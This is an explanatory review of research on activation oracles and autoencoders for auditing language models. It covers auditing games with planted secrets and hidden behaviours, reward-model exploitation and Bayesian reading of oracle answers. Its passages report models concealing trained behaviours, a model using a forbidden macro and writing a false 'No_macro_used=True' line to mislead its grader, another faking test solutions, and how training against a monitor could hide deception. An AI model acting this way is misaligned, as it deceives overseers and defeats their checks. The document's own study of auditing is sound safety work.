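A linear probe trained to distinguish test transcripts from real use could also measure evaluation awareness. It is a useful check on an oracle because it is too simple to add details that aren't in the activations. If the probe and the oracle both detect a signal, the oracle's answer is less likely to be a fabrication.

A probe would not supply the missing ground truth about what the model believed, because its training labels would record only where each transcript came from. The probe could therefore learn to recognise benchmark formatting. If it agreed with an oracle, that would show that both had detected a difference, but not what the difference was.

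Probes also provide a baseline for judging oracles. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks from a collection of hard problems about models' written reasoning. The oracles quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. Both methods may have extracted all the available information, or the training may not have taught the oracles to use their greater capacity. Either way, someone with a fixed question and enough labelled examples has little reason to use an oracle. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, but answers to these are also harder to mark right or wrong.

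### Testing a claimed cause by editing the prompt

Many claims about what a model believed also suggest why it acted. Suppose a model bypassed its permissions and an oracle reports that the model considered this legitimate. The report is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. An auditor can test some such claims by changing the supposed cause and running the model again.

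*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes in this way. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a random-number function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the results in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies, so the names were largely responsible.

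They then tested whether activation readers help predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also query an oracle, an autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models they studied. On Gemma, access to the oracle lowered the AUC by 0.001 to 0.005, depending on the number of queries allowed, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

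The tools sometimes revealed something useful and sometimes misled Claude. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

In a blog post of the same name, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. They add that auditors often take readings after a model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may differ greatly from an intention to deceive. However, most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer traces.

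### Whether an answer that needs confirmation adds anything

Auditors who cannot trust an oracle's answers without other evidence usually justify using it because its answers suggest what to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using a reader to generate hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to check them. For example, the descriptions of a Russian-speaking user gave the researchers something to search for in the training data.

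Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best in the cases that matter least to auditors. Auditors can test an explanation of why a model gave an arithmetic answer or switched languages. They have far fewer ways to test whether a production model has a hidden goal, so a hypothesis about one may remain unresolved indefinitely.

Karvonen and colleagues question whether the readers were needed even to suggest the explanations in Anthropic's case studies. They gave two older Claude models, which had finished training before Anthropic published the studies, a description of each behaviour but no activations, and asked for five possible causes. The table shows how often, in ten attempts, the published explanation was the first guess or among the first three. In the last case, Claude kept giving a memorised wrong answer although its own working led to the right one.

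| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The researchers knew the explanations when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, the results weaken the argument that readers are valuable because they produce ideas nobody would otherwise have had. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always guess an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 tries. Choosing among the guesses is harder, and in their experiment with edited prompts they found no benefit from using readers to choose.

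They still think readers can be useful for searching many transcripts for unusual signals and for suggesting what a fine-tuned model might be hiding. In those cases, nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to explain.

The value of a suggestion also depends on the cost of testing it. Karvonen and colleagues' system can investigate a behaviour with 5 to 15 prompt edits for one or two dollars, so an auditor could try every plausible guess. Retraining a large model to find out whether certain examples caused a fault is far more expensive. Opus 4.5 ranked the translated prompts first in only three of its ten attempts, and a reader that reliably ranked the right explanation first would save a good deal of work.

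## What an oracle's answer can contribute to a safety audit

An oracle is worth using in an audit if it leads the auditor to hidden behaviour that other methods would miss or take longer to find. Researchers measure this with auditing games. They train a model to have a secret or an unwanted behaviour, give an auditor a set of tools, and see whether the auditor discovers it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four such games from earlier research to compare their results with those of older tools.

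### Planted secrets and harmful fine-tuning

Three of the games involve secrets. In Taboo, the oracle has to name the target's secret word. In the second game, Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction encoded in base64 and follows it without revealing it. In the third, Gemma-2-9B has learned the user's gender during fine-tuning but denies knowing it. In each game, the experimenters asked the target for its secret, gave the oracle the activations from that prompt, and asked the oracle one question.

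The oracle named 21 per cent of the secret words, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. It recovered 59 per cent of the hidden instructions, compared with 52 per cent. On gender, where guessing would be right half the time, it scored 97 per cent and again beat the earlier internal tools. Those tools needed a hand-tuned procedure of up to four steps for each kind of secret. The strongest method that used only the model's text was to begin a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three kinds of secret.

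The conditions were easier than they would be in a real audit. For each game, Karvonen and colleagues used known answers to choose the better of two questions. A question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" also presupposes that there is one. Because anyone can decode base64, an auditor with the prompt could have read the hidden instruction without an oracle.

The fourth game uses the six models trained to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and the auditor has to work out what the fine-tuning did. The researchers gave each model and its original a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle then produced ten descriptions of the difference between their activations over the first ten tokens. An agent built on GPT-5 read the descriptions and, in some runs, also questioned both models. It then submitted a hypothesis, which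 another model scored from 1 to 5.

The agent scored about 2 on average, which is the mark for naming the topic. An older method that also analyses differences in activations scored about the same, but it needed tuning over roughly 100 trial outputs. Both did slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models.

Karvonen and colleagues consider a score of 2 close to the maximum for these models. But the marking scheme gives a 3 for naming the topic and hinting that something is wrong with it, and the models still gave bad advice within their topics. The oracle gave the agent a usable clue, but the agent generally didn't follow it up. An agent that saw "finance" and then asked the model for investment advice might have found the problem.

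### Why secret-word scores differ so much

Other researchers have repeated the secret-word test with very different results. Bauer and colleagues report an oracle that named the word 46.6 per cent of the time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B reached 94 per cent. Most of the variation in that study came from the target model and what it was doing. The table shows that oracle's average score over five words.

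| Target's training | Target gives a hint | Target responds to a demand for the word |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, game only | 94% | 74% |
| Cooperative, half ordinary conversation | 78% | 40% |
| Strict, game only | 44% | 0% |
| Strict, half ordinary conversation | 42% | 1% |

A target has to use its secret word to compose a hint, so the word is likely to be prominent in the activations then, but a refusal to answer doesn't require the word. Mixing ordinary conversation into the target's training also made the word harder to read from the activations when someone demanded it, perhaps because the target no longer treated every prompt as part of the game.

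Karvonen and colleagues measured their 21 per cent on prompts that demanded the word, given to models whose training was 90 per cent ordinary conversation. The low score is in line with the table, although the base model, the words and the choice of tokens also differed. Their comparison of the full prompt with a single token showed that the choice of tokens alone can change the score severalfold.

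Bauer and colleagues report a similar figure, 94.3 per cent, but the two are not comparable because theirs counts only the answers that passed their agreement filter. Neither figure can be used to predict how often an oracle would find a secret in an unfamiliar model, especially one that refuses to discuss it.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

An auditor would rarely be looking for a single word. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 broader behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, such as constant flattery, invented citations on AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made 56 models, four for each behaviour. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using either a weaker method that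 only showed it good replies or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. For the oracle tool, the researchers collected activations from 50 general prompts, queried the oracle five times at each token, and filtered the answers before the agent saw them.

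With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. This tool used another model to write varied fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Oracles were one of the two strongest tools that used the model's internals and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but the best text-based tools did better.

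How much the internal tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with the five internal tools, compared with 40.2 per cent with chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. A tool can lower the success rate when the agent follows false leads from it and spends time that would have gone to better questions.

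The benefit was uneven across behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an oracle, while two of the text-based tools reached 15 of 16. Another group gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped with these models. The agent succeeded when a tool made the target write the user's messages, because the target then invented users who worked at Anthropic.

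Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder run on this model picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might make better use of the same output, so these results measure the combination of tool and investigator. They also come from one base model and from behaviours that the researchers deliberately trained into it. Such behaviours may leave clearer traces than those that emerge on their own.

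### Finding the motive behind many behaviours

The most demanding test of an activation reader used an autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models. Its makers first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. To succeed, an auditor has to establish that the model knows it is exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just notice a behavior such as putting chocolate in recipes.

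In earlier versions of this game, auditors succeeded by finding the documents in the training data or by using a sparse autoencoder trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could succeed without either. They trained their autoencoder on general text, starting from the suspect model's weights. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original experiment.

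According to Anthropic, when agents had no access to the training data, those with the autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while those without it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other internal tools. In a typical win, the agent prompted the suspect model to show one of its odd behaviours, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations across the reply, and found one that identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The Oxford documents were not in the autoencoder's training text, so the information must have come from the activations or from the weights the autoencoder inherited from the suspect model.

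This is a modest success, since about six in seven runs failed even in the best case. If each run had an independent 13 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one of ten runs would succeed about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87^10). But the auditor would then have ten conflicting reports and still need to work out which one was right.

The researchers also changed the marking scheme because they thought it gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. They added a clause to reward such evidence and tuned the scheme until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports. The change is defensible, because the auditor's task is to discover the motive by any means, but it favours tools that read the model's internals.

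The autoencoder helped agents identify the motive by connecting a behaviour they had already seen with the idea of reward-model errors. Agents that had it did not find significantly more of the individual biases. The result also depended on reading the right layer.

Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training did not need the autoencoder, and it came close to distracting them. Many searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with the whole training set did worse because they assumed the cause was in the later stages and searched there. The autoencoder did raise their success rate. A developer auditing its own model can usually search the training data, so a tool that reads activations is most useful when it is not obvious where in the data to look, or when no particular documents caused the problem.

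### Use in audits before release

Anthropic used autoencoders in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, they helped researchers trace the model's replies in foreign languages to faulty training examples and explain why it had ignored a tool's result. Researchers also used them to estimate how often the model recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

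During the audit of Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task in which the model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, while the model's own text contained no such reasoning. A careful reader of the script could have spotted the false statement, but the descriptions added a motive, which matters to an auditor deciding whether the line was a careless mistake or an attempt to deceive.

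Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports on its tests of the model, including a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, an earlier version of Mythos Preview described the model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability* notes that this earlier version may invent things, and that the auditors treated consistent mentions of a concept at several positions as solid evidence.

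Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic typically build these readers from early stages of a Claude model's training and find that the readers work well on later versions, though they did not study this carefully. Starting early means that the reader can be ready before the final model is. The reader also starts from a model that has not yet acquired any behaviours that emerge late in training. The blind spots found in oracles suggest that this could be an advantage, but nobody has tested this on an autoencoder for a production model.

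The readers require a lot of computation, which limits how auditors can use them. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's largest, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token while a model is in training, so auditors apply a reader to transcripts that have already attracted attention. In May 2026, the researchers said they planned to include checks for unspoken evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits.

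All of these uses involved autoencoders. The evidence for activation oracles in audits comes from games with planted secrets and behaviours.

### How far one answer should move an auditor

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and asks an oracle whether the model has one. Suppose also that the oracle answers "yes" for 60 per cent of models with a hidden goal and 10 per cent of models without one. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

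Out of 1,000 such models, 20 have a hidden goal. The oracle answers "yes" for 12 of them and misses 8. Of the 980 models without a hidden goal, it answers "yes" for 98 and "no" for 882.

probability of a hidden goal after "yes" = 12 / (12 + 98) ≈ 11%

probability of a hidden goal after "no" = 8 / (8 + 882) ≈ 0.9%

A "yes" raises the probability of a hidden goal more than fivefold, yet about eight out of nine such answers are false alarms. A "no" roughly halves an already small probability. Neither answer would justify releasing or withholding a model, but a "yes" could be a good reason to investigate. An auditor with time to examine 110 of the 1,000 models closely would expect to come across about two hidden goals by choosing at random, and 12 by choosing the models that got a "yes".

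When the behaviour is rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. If false alarms fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a "yes" would raise the probability to about 55 per cent. This is a reason to value what a reader mentions unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an answer to a direct question, because the question gives an oracle something plausible to agree with. Suppose that an unprompted description mentions a hidden goal for only 20 per cent of the models that have one, but for 1 per cent of those that don't. A mention would raise the probability to 29 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a "yes" to the direct question. The absence of a mention would barely lower it, from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

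### Why the error rates are unknown

To measure the detection rate, researchers would need a collection of models known to have real hidden goals, and no such collection exists. They use planted behaviours instead, and success depends on how those behaviours were planted. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, averaged over all the tools tested. The researchers say they don't know which training method best approximates the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that ordinary training changes a model in many more ways than the narrow fine-tuning in their tests.

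Measuring the false-alarm rate requires models known to have no hidden goal, which is just as hard to establish. Auditing games often don't measure this rate. In *AuditBench*, every target has a planted behaviour, and an agent gets ten guesses and isn't penalised for wrong ones. The base model also had odd behaviours, so a guess scored as wrong might describe a real behaviour.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent audit three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and two harmless ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, but a test this small can establish little about how reliable an audit is. An audit that detects only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, and one that wrongly flags 78 per cent of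 harmless models would clear two out of two about as often. The saboteurs were also not trained to hide what they were doing. The experiment tested a whole audit process, so it gives no error rate for an oracle.

### Asking again

An auditor who gets a "yes" will want a second answer. If the answers were independent and had the same error rates, a second "yes" would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 11 to 42 per cent, and a third would raise it to 82 per cent. Independence here means that, among models without a hidden goal, a false alarm on one question doesn't make a false alarm on the next more likely.

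Repeated questions to one oracle don't meet this condition, because its answers can share a mistake. If whatever causes one false "yes" would also cause the next two, the probability after three "yes" answers is still 11 per cent, but an auditor who treated the answers as independent would calculate 82 per cent. Repeated "no" answers add no assurance if the oracle consistently misses what the auditor is asking about.

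To become more confident in the oracle's answer, the auditor needs evidence that could be wrong for different reasons, such as a search of the training data or a change to the prompt that tests the suspected cause. A second oracle helps somewhat, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if they share a base model and were trained on similar data.

### Whether oracles will get better

The researchers who have worked most closely with oracles disagree more about what to expect from them than about how they perform today. Jakkli and colleagues thought less of current oracles after their experiments, but they remain optimistic about the wider family of methods and expect that there are still easy improvements to make.

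Bauer and colleagues' own changes brought only marginal gains in capability, but they also think the failures of current oracles are no reason to abandon the approach. They see it as part of a research programme that Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind the LatentQA decoder, named "scalable end-to-end interpretability" in a December 2025 post. The idea is to train a model to translate internals into language on a task that needs no hand-written labels, so that it can improve with more data and more capable models. Tools that researchers build by hand for each question can't improve in this way.

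Some evidence suggests that more training helps. Karvonen and colleagues compared four training mixtures on 12 combinations of model and test, and the largest and most varied mixture gave the best result on ten of them. But adding data in this way may not keep improving results. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle gets steadily better at predicting nearby text as it trains, while most of its improvement on their benchmark comes in the first tenth of training. They warn that the oracle may be learning surface patterns of the text, so they expect the largest gains to come from a better training task.

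They hope that autoencoders will supply one, since reconstruction gives a training signal that comes from the activation itself. Early results are mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned autoencoders for Claude Opus 4.6 into oracles by training them to answer questions. These oracles did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations. But oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding text were often about as good and took less compute to train, and more training as an autoencoder did not reliably produce a better oracle.

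Even a much better oracle would have to compete with methods that need only the model's text, which are also improving. Karvonen and colleagues ran a small informal test in which Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three details wrong. Their oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were among the errors. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own claims worked about as well. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most useful when there is little text to read, as with models that do much of their reasoning in hidden vectors.

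Another argument for oracles is that a model trying to deceive its auditors can choose its words but may have less control over its activations. If so, an oracle could become more valuable than text-based methods as models get better at concealment, even if it does worse on today's tests. *AuditBench* offers little support for this so far, because internal tools helped least on the models trained most strongly not to confess. However, that training taught the models to keep a secret in conversation. It did not make them try to mislead an investigator, which is the case the argument is about.

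An oracle could also become less reliable because of how developers use it. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever an oracle reports deception. The reports may become rarer because the model deceives less, or because training has changed how the model represents deception so that the oracle no longer recognises it. The oracle's answers would look equally reassuring in either case. A milder version of this problem arises if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the audit, since this favours versions whose faults the oracle misses. Developers can reduce the risk by reserving some activation-reading tools and tests for checking the finished model.
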